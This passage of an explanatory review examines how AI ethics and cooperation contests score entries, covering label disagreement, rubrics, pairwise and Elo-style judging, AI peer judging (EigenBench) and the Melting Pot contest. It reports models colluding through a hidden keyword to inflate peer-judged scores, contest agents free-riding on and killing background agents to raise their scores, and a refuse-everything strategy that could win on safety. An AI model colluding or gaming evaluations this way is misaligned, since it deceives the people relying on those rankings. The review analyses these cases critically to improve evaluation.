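| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know more about moral considerations than their free-form answers show. The change in order is more troubling for a contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from first to fifth, while LLaMA 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, rises from last to third. The rank correlation between the columns is only 0.14. Listing considerations is probably the easier task, since a long list can cover many points without weighing them against each other. Zhu and Lazar accept that the tasks call for different abilities.

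The wording of the criteria also affects scores. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the dataset's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. An equal rise for every model would not change a ranking, but it would affect any claim about how well the models reason.

Human judges may not solve the problem, because they may reward fluent writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated a language model's moral explanations above explanations written by people, although the model did not pass for human.

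A good explanation may also have little to do with why the system acted. None of the 69 papers checked whether a model's stated reasons were the basis of its verdict. Organisers could run a partial check by changing the facts. If a robot says it refused the daughter a beer because she is fifteen, they can make her thirty and ask again. If it still refuses and gives no other reason, her age probably wasn't why it refused. Without such checks, a ranking of reasons shows only which entry writes the best explanations by the judges' criteria.

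### New tests of moral competence

Several proposals from 2026 try to test more than whether a model gives good explanations. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a plan in *Nature* for measuring moral competence, the ability to give appropriate answers for morally relevant reasons. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, they want new cases that models cannot have memorised, with details that testers can vary. For example, a competent system should judge that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable to protect a surprise party, and its judgement should not depend on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

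A contest could build this into its scoring by using pairs of scenarios, one that calls for a refusal and one that does not. A robot that refuses everything gets half of the scenarios right, but it scores zero if it earns points only for getting both scenarios in a pair right. The organisers still have to decide which details are relevant, and people disagree about some of them, such as whether a parent's permission makes the beer acceptable. Haas and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that different cultures may need their own tests.

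Other proposals try to do without human answers altogether. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) recommends checking whether a system meets certain structural conditions before deciding which values it should have. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for transitivity. If a system puts safety above privacy and privacy above obedience, it should also put safety above obedience. Organisers can check this without deciding which value should come first. But a robot that always put obedience first would pass this test and still follow a harmful order, such as the one to deliver the bleach.

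*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether models still pick out the same moral features after testers add irrelevant material. Across eight models, the additions changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on the content of those features. This is encouraging, but a model could overlook the same important feature every time, so consistency tests can expose unreliable entries without showing that reliable ones behave well.

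It is also debatable whether "competence" is the right word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. Organisers who claim only to rank behaviour don't have to settle this.

### Is the problem special to ethics?

Researchers also disagree about what "intelligence" and "reasoning" mean. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1 per cent of the total, so ethics cannot account for most of these weaknesses.

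Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, in detail. They consider it generally valid as a test of school maths, but want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. LaCroix and Luccioni make a similar complaint, that an otherwise acceptable score becomes misleading when people say it measures something broader than it does.

Ethics tests have an additional difficulty, because people may dispute whether the individual answers are right as well as what the score means. People may also dispute whether GSM8K measures reasoning, but they agree on the answer to each problem. The medical experts who outlined the same organs differently were at least looking for a real edge, while a disputed moral case may have no equivalent fact to find.

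Organisers can still run some of the standard checks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should be distinguishable from the results of tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If an ethics ranking of household robots closely matched a ranking by writing skill but not an ethics ranking of the same robots in a care home, it would probably be measuring writing skill.

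Existing evidence gives little reason to expect different tests of a model's ethics to agree. Kierans and colleagues describe a study that gave language models two tests based on the same theory of moral values, one about abstract principles and the other about concrete violations. The models were consistent within each test, but their answers to the two tests conflicted. A contest that used only one of the tests could have produced a stable ranking without revealing the conflict.

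## How can entries be scored when the judges disagree?

A contest's organisers show 100 people a video of a robot bringing a seventeen-year-old a beer, and 60 of them call the robot's action wrong. To score the entries' judgements, the organisers must turn those answers into a target. The usual target is the majority label, here "wrong". The alternative is a soft label, which keeps the split of 60 per cent "wrong" and 40 per cent "not wrong".

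### Majority labels and soft labels

The choice of target can reverse a ranking. Suppose a contest has many cases with this split, and entry A always answers "wrong" while entry B answers "wrong" 60 per cent of the time.

| | Entry A | Entry B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Gap between the entry's share of "wrong" answers and the raters' (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0 | B |

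*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) sets out the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps for all the labels. Entry A is 0.4 too high on "wrong" and 0.4 too low on "not wrong", so its distance is 0.8.

Entry B does badly against the majority only because it picks its answers at random. If it instead stated a probability of 60 per cent, and the organisers counted the more probable answer, it would also score 1.0, and the majority label could not distinguish the two entries. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports a real case in which two models gave the same top answer, but one was eight times as far from the raters' split on a standard measure.

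Soft labels need a lot of raters. If 60 per cent of the population would call the act wrong and the organisers ask only five people, exactly three of the five will call it wrong about 35 per cent of the time. An entry that predicted the true figure would still differ from the five raters' split by about 17 percentage points on average.

With so few raters, an entry can also gain by exaggerating. If 90 per cent of the population would call an act wrong, five raters will probably all say so. An entry that answers 100 per cent misses the raters' result by 10 points on average, while one that gives the correct 90 per cent misses it by almost 12. The soft Brier score, which squares the gaps before adding them up, removes this incentive because the true percentage gives the best expected score however few raters there are.

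### The Learning With Disagreements contests

Learning With Disagreements is a series of contests in which teams predict how people's answers will split. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which used four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another. None of the datasets is about ethics, but the organisers had the same scoring problem.

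In the first task, teams predicted the split of answers for each item, and in the second, they predicted each rater's answer. The organisers scored the predicted splits on irony and on whether one statement follows from another using forms of the Manhattan distance. For sarcasm and paraphrases, which raters had judged on a numerical scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. If every rater gives a reply 5 out of 6 for sarcasm, an entry that predicts 4 is off by 1 and an entry that predicts 1 is off by 4. Both entries would get the same score under the Manhattan distance.

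Fifty-three people registered. Leonardelli and colleagues report that 15 teams submitted predictions, but their results list only 13 teams and two simple baselines, so the 15 may include the baselines. Nine teams have results in the second task.

One baseline gave the most frequent answer in the training data for every item. It came eighth in the first task, ahead of six of the 13 teams, and fifth in the second, ahead of five of the nine. The ranking makes some teams look worse than they were, because several had entered only one dataset and the organisers filled the gaps with the results of random guessing. A team that tied for first on the only dataset it entered came ninth overall. But one team entered all four datasets and still ranked below the baseline. In an ethics contest that scored soft labels, an entry that predicted a 60–40 split for every request could also finish mid-table.

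The organisers also accounted for chance by having entries share a place if they did not differ significantly from the best entry in their group in a statistical test. On paraphrases, three teams tied for first with distances of 0.983, 1.120 and 1.200, which many contests would have ranked first, second and third.

All three leading teams first predicted each rater's answers and then added up the predictions. The winners found that examples of a rater's earlier answers helped a great deal, while demographic details such as age and gender hardly mattered. Another team, which used a different kind of model, benefited from knowing raters' nationality and ethnicity. But every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest partly measured how well the entries had learned the habits of particular people. Two of the datasets had only four raters each.

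Testing against new raters is a straightforward check on this. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), the researchers trained models on the answers of 80 of their 100 raters and scored the models against the other 20, and their conclusions held.

The 2023 round was closer to ethics, with datasets on hate speech, misogyny, offensive language and abuse of chatbots. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 130 groups registered and about 30 submitted predictions. The official ranking used soft labels. A second ranking, by majority label, had a different winner.

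That year's soft score was cross-entropy, which penalises an entry for giving a low probability to an answer that raters chose. In principle, an entry that gives "wrong" a probability of 100% gets an infinite penalty if a single rater disagrees. Even a perfect prediction scores worse when raters split 60–40 than when they are unanimous. The organisers dropped cross-entropy for the 2025 round, partly because of problems like these.

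Majority labels and soft labels both leave out who gave each rating, as one of the 2023 datasets shows. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people from a control group rated tweets about Brexit and immigration. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group did not. A three–three tie has no majority, so the organisers chose the label at random. A 50–50 soft label is more accurate, but an entry could match it perfectly without predicting which people would see the tweet as hateful. A task added in 2025 keeps that information because entries must predict each person's rating.

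The first round, in 2021, drew hardly any entries, though more than 100 research groups had downloaded the data. The organisers suspected that their baselines were too hard to beat, or that few teams knew enough about both language and images. They deliberately kept the baselines simple in later rounds. An organiser who wants more entries may therefore be tempted to leave out the strong baselines that would show how little the entries add.

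### What does matching opinion have to do with behaving well?

A robot must either bring a beer or refuse, even when raters disagree about which it should do. If 40 per cent of raters approve of giving beer to a seventeen-year-old, a robot that copied them by acting at random would give it to 40 out of every 100 who asked. Hardly any rater would want that, because those who object want it to refuse every time and the rest presumably see no reason to decide at random. Rare answers are a more serious problem. If three raters in 100 approve of bringing bleach to a baby, by mistake or as a joke, a robot that matches them exactly will bring it three times in 100.

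Soft labels are therefore a reasonable target for predicting opinion but a bad one for conduct. Predicting opinion and applying a norm are separate abilities, as Kierans and colleagues argue.

Predicting disagreement could still help a robot decide how to act. A robot that expects people to disagree about a request could check with the mother first, and one that expects near-unanimity could act or refuse without checking. Organisers could reward this by giving full marks for checking when between 30 and 70 per cent of raters object. They would then be scoring conduct, but by their own norm that a robot should ask when people disagree, and some raters might prefer it to decide without asking.

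### Rubrics for reasons

Organisers who score an entry's reasons instead of its verdicts need criteria for good reasons. The judges of the 2021 household-robot contest had a rubric of four broad scales. MoReBench, the dataset from which Zhu and Lazar took their 100 cases, has much narrower criteria. To build it, Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with degrees or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. Each case has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed every set.

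Some of the cases are everyday requests for advice. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user wonders whether to eat it anyway. In other cases, the AI system itself must decide what to do, for example as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

Every criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. The score is the share of the total weight on which a response does the right thing, either by meeting a positive criterion or by avoiding a negative one. A simplified rubric for the meal might look like this:

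| Criterion | Weight | Response | Weight earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the friend's effort | +3 | Does so | 3 |
| Suggests a tactful way to eat less | +2 | Does not | 0 |
| Recommends insulting the cooking | −3 | Does not | 3 |

The response scores 6 of 8 points, or 75 per cent. A blank page would score 3 of 8 for not insulting anyone. Negative criteria are much rarer in the real dataset and carry about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank page would score roughly 10 per cent there.

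An AI model, GPT-oss-120b, marks the responses. To test it, two human experts independently marked the same responses and agreed well with each other. The model scored about 76 out of 100 for matching the experts' marks in the weakest of five categories. GPT-5 scored 77 on the same measure but cost about 80 times as much. Chiu and colleagues also ranked GPT-oss-120b itself. Its results were unremarkable, and it had the lowest score of all for avoiding harm, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself.

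The main results cover 14 models from 2025. On average, they satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 per cent of those on weighing considerations logically. The other three groups of criteria, on spotting what matters, reasoning clearly and giving useful help, averaged between 50 and 54 per cent. The models may be better at avoiding harm than at reasoning, but the gap may also come from the scoring, because a model can often avoid harmful advice by leaving something out, while it has to write something to get credit for logic.

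The amount of reasoning text scored for each model may also have affected the ranking. Chiu and colleagues mainly scored the models' intermediate reasoning, not their final answers. They had the full reasoning for open models but generally only a generated summary for closed ones. Two open Qwen models came top on three of the five groups of criteria, while the closed Gemini models were at or near the bottom on most of them. In several families a smaller model beat the largest one, perhaps because smaller models spell out more of their steps.

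To correct for this, Chiu and colleagues also multiplied each model's score by 1,000 and divided it by the average length of its responses in characters. In four of the five families they compared, the largest model then came first. The correction removes the reward for padding but rewards very short responses. An entry that averaged 100 characters per case and earned 10 points would score 100 after the correction.

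The best evidence for this method comes from an experiment with 30 of the cases. One group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion, and another group did so for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of answers had almost identical average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. The rubrics therefore seem to allow good answers to reach opposite verdicts, although 30 cases are too few to rule out a small bias. More than 80 per cent of the experts who wrote the criteria came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and people elsewhere might disagree about what a good answer has to consider.

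A separate set of 150 cases has rubrics written for particular moral theories. The models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian rubrics and 64.8 per cent on utilitarian ones, but only 56.7 per cent on rubrics for contractarianism, which treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people. If organisers adopted one theory as their standard, their choice would therefore also affect how hard the contest was.

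### The same verdict for different reasons

Rubrics would be unnecessary if entries that reached the same verdicts as people also gave the same reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 short moral cases. Three people and seven language models judged each case and, in most kinds of case, chose their reasons from a fixed list.

The three strongest models matched the human majority on 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of the cases. The gap is about three cases in 500, so a contest scored on verdicts could not have ranked them with any confidence.

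The models' reasons matched people's much less well. In one case, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver must pay the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the 100 cases about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9 per cent, while the strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time.

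Machidon and colleagues also compared the moral principles that people and models cited, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. They divided the number of principles both judges in a pair cited by the number that either cited. If one judge cites harm and respect and the other cites harm and honesty, the overlap is one in three.

| | Between people | Between the strongest models | Between people and models |
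|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles in cases about excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

People hardly agreed with each other about principles (first column), and the models agreed with people only slightly less (last column). The difference over "irrelevant" and "morally wrong" is better evidence than these low figures that models and people reason differently, or at least describe their reasons differently.

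Scoring entries on their reasons could separate some that scoring on verdicts can't. Claude and Gemini agreed with the majority almost equally often, but Claude's reasons were distributed much more like people's. That distribution isn't clearly better, because the raters came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background. In one case, all three raters agreed that a man who had sold a customer a nice truck deserved to have the customer recommend him to others. The strongest models gave the opposite verdict, and plenty of people would agree with them.

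If a contest gave points for matching the raters' reasons, a team could also raise its score without changing any verdicts. In the cases about excuses, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle and models cited it far less, so an entry could gain points by mentioning promises more often.

### Comparing two entries at a time

Judges who can't agree on what a perfect performance looks like may still be able to say which of two performances is better. MineRL BASALT, a contest held in 2021 and 2022, used such comparisons. Teams built agents for four tasks in the game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals and building a house that suited its village. No program can score how scenic a waterfall is, so human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and picked the better one or declared a draw.

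The organisers then had to turn thousands of comparisons into a ranking. Chess players do this with Elo ratings. The expected result for player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

where 1 is a win and 0 a loss. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), and B's changes by the same amount in the other direction. With K set at 32, an agent rated 1700 that beats one rated 1500 gains about 8 points, because everyone expected it to win. If it loses, it drops by about 24.

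BASALT used TrueSkill, a system developed for online games. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Each comparison changes a new agent's rating more than an established agent's. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) explains that Elo has no such measure and works only for two players at a time, whereas TrueSkill could also handle judges who compare several agents at once.

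Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the first contest. The judges made thousands of comparisons, but about 80 per cent were draws. Ten teams entered all four tasks. The organisers put the ratings for each task on a common scale and averaged them, and the top three came out very close:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL |
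|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Making a waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Penning animals | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| Building a house | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Shah and colleagues accept that a second evaluation might have ranked these three differently. Averaging scores across tasks affected the ranking at least as much as chance did. KAIROS did worse than both rivals on three of the four tasks and won because of its score on the waterfall task. Without that task it would have come fourth. An average lets one excellent result make up for several mediocre ones, which may be fine when the tasks are like making waterfalls but is harder to accept if the mediocre results are on tasks about keeping a baby safe.

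BASALT's public leaderboard had too few comparisons to be reliable, and the final order was completely different. Shah and colleagues suspect that the unreliable leaderboard and the difficulty of telling whether a change had improved an agent put entrants off. A sister contest with an automatic score drew about 450 registrations and 1,190 submissions, while BASALT drew about 300 registrations and 271 submissions. This fits the idea that teams avoid contests in which they can't measure their progress, although Shah and colleagues also blame a confusing submission system and very hard tasks.

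*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the second contest drew 63 teams, up from 37. The organisers think it helped that they had added an introductory task with an automatic score. But 11 teams beat the baselines, only one more than the year before, so most of the newcomers were probably beginners.

Sixty-five paid online workers supplied 3,049 valid comparisons, after the organisers threw out 417 poor ones. Each worker had to pass a test on Minecraft and explain every choice in writing, which made careless answers easier to spot. Draws fell to between 28 and 44 per cent, depending on the task. The judging took 273 hours, or a little over five minutes per comparison.

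GoUp clearly won this time, averaging 0.73 against 0.13 and 0.06 for the next two teams. The organisers had also entered two human players, who averaged 2.43 and 2.17, and an agent that pressed keys at random, which averaged −1.35. These baselines are useful because ratings from comparisons are only relative. If every household robot in a contest were dangerous, one of them would still come first. Comparing the winner with a careful human and a robot that acts at random would show roughly how good first place was.

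The judges also answered narrower questions, such as which agent seemed more human and which had caused less harm. Milani and colleagues advise organisers to check that the random agent does badly on all of these except harm, because an agent that wanders aimlessly rarely damages a village. Similarly, a robot that did nothing in a household contest could win on safety.

Judges who compare videos also can't see how an agent produced its behaviour. The organisers wanted to encourage methods that learn from human feedback, but GoUp did well partly by scripting what its members knew about the game. KAIROS followed the contest's aim more closely and came ninth, but received one of the separate research prizes. In an ethics contest, judges who saw only a video couldn't tell whether a robot had refused the bleach because of the baby or had a jammed arm.

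### When majority preferences form a cycle

Ratings put the entries in a single order from best to worst. Such an order may not exist, even if every judge is perfectly consistent. For example, there could be three robots: Strict, which refuses whenever it is in doubt; Asker, which checks with the mother; and Helper, which does what it is told unless there is obvious danger.

| | First | Second | Third |
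|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, who cares most about safety | Strict | Asker | Helper |
| Judge 2, who wants the family to decide | Asker | Helper | Strict |
| Judge 3, who wants quick answers and no interruptions | Helper | Strict | Asker |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer Strict to Asker, judges 1 and 2 prefer Asker to Helper, and judges 2 and 3 prefer Helper to Strict. Each robot therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so whichever robot the organisers put first, a majority of the judges will prefer a different one.

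More judging won't help if the judges really hold these views. A knockout would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the schedule. If Strict meets Asker first, Strict goes through and loses the final to Helper. If Asker meets Helper first, Asker goes through and loses the final to Strict. In an Elo or TrueSkill table, the three ratings should come out about equal because each robot wins half of its comparisons, and chance or an uneven number of comparisons would settle the order. An organiser who saw only the ratings would think the robots were equally good, when the judges have strong and incompatible preferences.

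Cycles need not be common. If three judges ranked three robots at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 per cent, would form a cycle. Judges who broadly agree will produce fewer cycles, but cycles become more likely as the number of entries grows and when judges care about different things, as people do in ethics.

### Letting AI models judge one another

Human comparisons are slow and expensive. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses the models under test as judges. The researchers choose a set of questions and write a "constitution", a list of criteria for a quality such as kindness. Two models answer a question without being shown the criteria. A third, which isn't told which models wrote the answers, comments on each answer and picks the one that fits the criteria better, or declares a tie. It also compares the answers in the opposite order,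 and if it then picks the other answer, the comparison counts as a tie.

From these comparisons, Chang and colleagues estimate how often each judge would choose each model's answer as the best. They then average the judges' views, but give more weight to judges that score well themselves. This sounds circular, since the scores depend on the weights and the weights on the scores, but there is exactly one set of scores that fits. A small example shows what the weighting does:

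| | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Judge B | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Judge C | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Plain average | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Weighted score | 44% | 46% | 10% |

Model A wins the plain average because C strongly prefers it. But all three judges, including C itself, rate C's answers poorly, so C's opinion gets only a tenth of the weight, and B wins the weighted average. Multiplying each judge's figure for B by that judge's own score and adding the results gives B's score: 0.44 × 50 + 0.46 × 50 + 0.10 × 10 = 46.

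The weighting assumes that models which behave better are also better judges. Chang and colleagues think this is plausible for kindness but may not hold for other qualities, since a plain-spoken model isn't necessarily good at recognising plain speaking. Another problem in ethics is that the other judges will probably give low scores to a judge with an unusual moral outlook, which reduces its influence whether or not its outlook is mistaken.

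Chang and colleagues compared the models with seven people, who each judged answers to about 50 questions. They measured the distance between each pair of judges' overall assessments on a scale from 0 to 2. The average distance was 0.3133 between humans and 0.3130 between humans and models. They conclude that models approximate human judges about as well as humans approximate each other. But the human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it is about 0.366, so the humans were further from one another than from the models. Some of that extra distance may be noise, because each person made relatively few judgements. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and some of the human judges were authors of the paper.

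A second test used graduate-level science questions, which have known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking. The correlation is strong, but the method put the fourth-best model first and the best model third. The result is also weaker evidence about ethics than about science, because a model that knows more physics should be better at marking physics answers.

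The scores for kindness depended somewhat on the questions. When Chang and colleagues replaced questions from a Reddit forum with requests people had written for AI assistants, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first among five models, but Grok 4 rose from fourth to second and GPT 4.1 fell from third to last. The rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.4. In a similar test on conservatism, rewording the criteria made much less difference.

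Asking the models to rate themselves would have taken fewer resources, but the results would have been misleading. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness, but its peers ranked it sixth of eight, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks of any model and came third.

A single AI judge can also contradict itself, which is a different problem from a cycle among several consistent judges. When five small models compared answers without commenting on them first, their preferences were circular in 5 to 15 per cent of sets of three answers. When they commented first, 3 to 6 per cent were circular. Random choices would be circular 25 per cent of the time.

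The method's most obvious weakness in a contest is collusion. Chang and colleagues told some of the models to use the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number increased from one to five alongside three honest models. The order of the honest models hardly changed, but a contest with a prize has to identify the winner correctly. A team could collude in the same way using a phrase that nobody else would notice, especially if it could enter several systems. Organisers could prevent this by using only judges that aren't in the contest, but they would then have to decide which judges to trust.

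## Did the winners of cooperation contests cooperate?

The winner of the 2023 Melting Pot contest cooperated with copies of itself, but often not with other agents. The evidence on the winner of the 2024 Concordia contest is less clear. Both contests were designed to rank AI agents by how well they cooperate, without asking judges to decide which actions are right.

### Scoring cooperation without moral labels

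The organisers build situations in which agents gain more by working together than by acting alone, and then measure each agent's reward. In Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot games, seven players pick apples, which stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns no reward, so each player has an incentive to leave it to the others. Observers can tell from a large harvest that at least one player cleaned the river, even if they disagree about ethics.

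In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) state that, for a contest to measure cooperation, an agent must do well if, and only if, it takes opportunities for mutual gain. The validity of the ranking depends on the "only if", because if an agent can also do well by exploiting others, a high score doesn't show that it cooperated.

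The Melting Pot organisers described their scenarios in two ways. *Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, promised settings in which agents must cooperate to earn a high return. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the contest's report, says only that the organisers chose scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while also promoting everyone's welfare. This condition is much weaker, because an agent in such a scenario may also be able to achieve its goals at others' expense.

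### How Melting Pot scored its entrants

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues devised the test that the contest used in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Each scenario combines a game world with a background population, a set of agents that the entrant's agents have never met. The entrant's agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small share of the traffic or most of it.

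The score is the average return of the entrant's own agents:

score = total return of the entrant's agents / number of the entrant's agents

The background agents' returns don't count. Suppose an entrant has two agents in a game of Clean Up with five background agents, and the group harvests 70 apples. The two agents could take turns at cleaning like everyone else, or they could only eat:

| | Everyone takes turns | The entrant's agents only eat |
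|---|---|---|
| Apples for each of the entrant's two agents | 10 | 20 |
| Apples for each of the five background agents | 10 | 6 |
| Total harvest | 70 | 70 |
| Contest score | 10 | 20 |

Free-riding doubles the score. The background agents' average would reveal this, but the average over all seven players would not, because the total harvest is the same. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues proposed measuring the background agents' average as a secondary score, along with how unequally returns were distributed among those agents. The 2023 contest ranked entrants only on the main score.

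Seventy-three teams submitted agents during development, when they could practise on 22 public scenarios. Twenty-three went on to the final, which used 51 held-out scenarios in four games. Almost a quarter of these were only partly hidden, because for ten days before the final teams could see their scores on 12 of them and adjust their agents, although they could not see the background agents' code.

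The measurements were precise. Each entry normally played 80 rounds of every scenario, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the leading teams barely overlapped. The order also stayed the same when Trivedi and colleagues dropped the best and worst quarters of the rounds. If they had rerun the final on the same scenarios, the same team would probably have won.

### What the winning program did

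The winning team, Marlshmallows, did not train an agent at all. It wrote a separate program by hand for each of the four games.

In one game, Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls and can knock one another out permanently. The winner's agents began with a fixed routine of turns and beam shots, and treated any neighbour that didn't perform the same routine as a stranger. Later they broke through walls to claim more territory and manoeuvred to shoot any stranger they could reach.

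The third game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Players collect red or green resources before they meet, and red represents defection, according to another team's notes. The winner's agents took green only when they could see no red. Of the eight entries whose abilities Trivedi and colleagues estimated, the winner had the lowest ability in this game.

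In Clean Up, the program was more cooperative. Its agents lined up along a wall, and the two closest to the water became cleaners while the others ate. But the cleaners left to eat once they had seen two or three other players in the water.

Trivedi and colleagues compared the returns of entrants' agents with those of the background agents and found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off. In one recorded game, two of an entrant's agents killed the only background agent and shared the territory.

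Background agents may earn poor returns even when the winner behaves well, because some of them were aggressors or always defected, and an agent that punishes them may be protecting cooperation. Leibo and colleagues had also found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own, so a good test should not simply reward generosity. However, the winner's routine in Territory: Rooms identified strangers by whether they knew the routine, regardless of what they had done, so a peaceful stranger would have failed it just as an aggressor would.

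Hand-written agents can cooperate. Another team, monkey_king, also wrote its rules by hand, and in the prisoner's dilemma its agents tried to cooperate and switched to defecting only after others had repeatedly defected on them. The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between their own group and strangers, and had not considered hand-written agents. They report that the problem was worse in the hand-written agents.

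Teams that trained their agents also had a reason not to cooperate under the scoring rule. Tess-v1 gave its agents more reward for killing another player in Territory: Rooms than for capturing a wall. MeltingTeam wrote that the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the rest. It trained its agents simply to cooperate because telling the two groups apart was difficult and it ran out of time.

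Averaging scores over the four games caused another problem. The top two teams ranked highest by doing extremely well in a few games, despite doing very badly in others, much as KAIROS won the Minecraft contest because of its waterfalls. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking the teams game by game would have prevented this, and that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour.

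### Inferring abilities from scores

*Beyond the high score*, a later study by Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), examined which abilities the entries' scores reflected. It used Measurement Layouts, a statistical method that infers a system's abilities from what each task demands and how well the system does on it. A teacher makes a similar inference when a pupil gets most sums right but fails those with fractions, and so seems weak at fractions. The method is Bayesian: it starts with a broad range of possible abilities, each with a probability, and narrows the range as it takes in scores.

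The contest's organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity (returning good or bad treatment in kind). Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate labels, which applied to exactly the same scenarios, and demands that were not associated with lower scores, leaving seven demands.

For each entry, the model estimates seven abilities and a "base chance", which applies wherever a demand is absent. It predicts a score in two steps:

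1. For each of the seven demands, take the matching ability if the scenario has that demand, and the base chance if it doesn't.
2. Multiply the seven numbers together.

Because the model multiplies, one strong ability can't make up for the lack of another. Multiplying also magnifies small differences in the base chance, since the prediction for a scenario with none of the seven demands is the base chance to the seventh power.

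The published estimates for the winner's best entry and one by the team labelled number 4 show how this works. The last two rows apply the model to those estimates:

| | Winner's best entry | Entry by team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability as a visitor | 0.974 | 0.508 |
| Following conventions | 0.570 | 0.700 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.820 |
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Predicted score with none of the demands | 0.29 | 0.23 |
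| Predicted score with reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The winner is ahead when a scenario makes none of these demands and behind when it demands reciprocity. Similarly, in the wider results, some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates than the leaders for reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers, while the leaders had higher base chances. Tešić and colleagues conclude that top teams may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought little advantage. Several trained agents had base chances about as high as the hand-written winner's, so this may not have been limited to one team.

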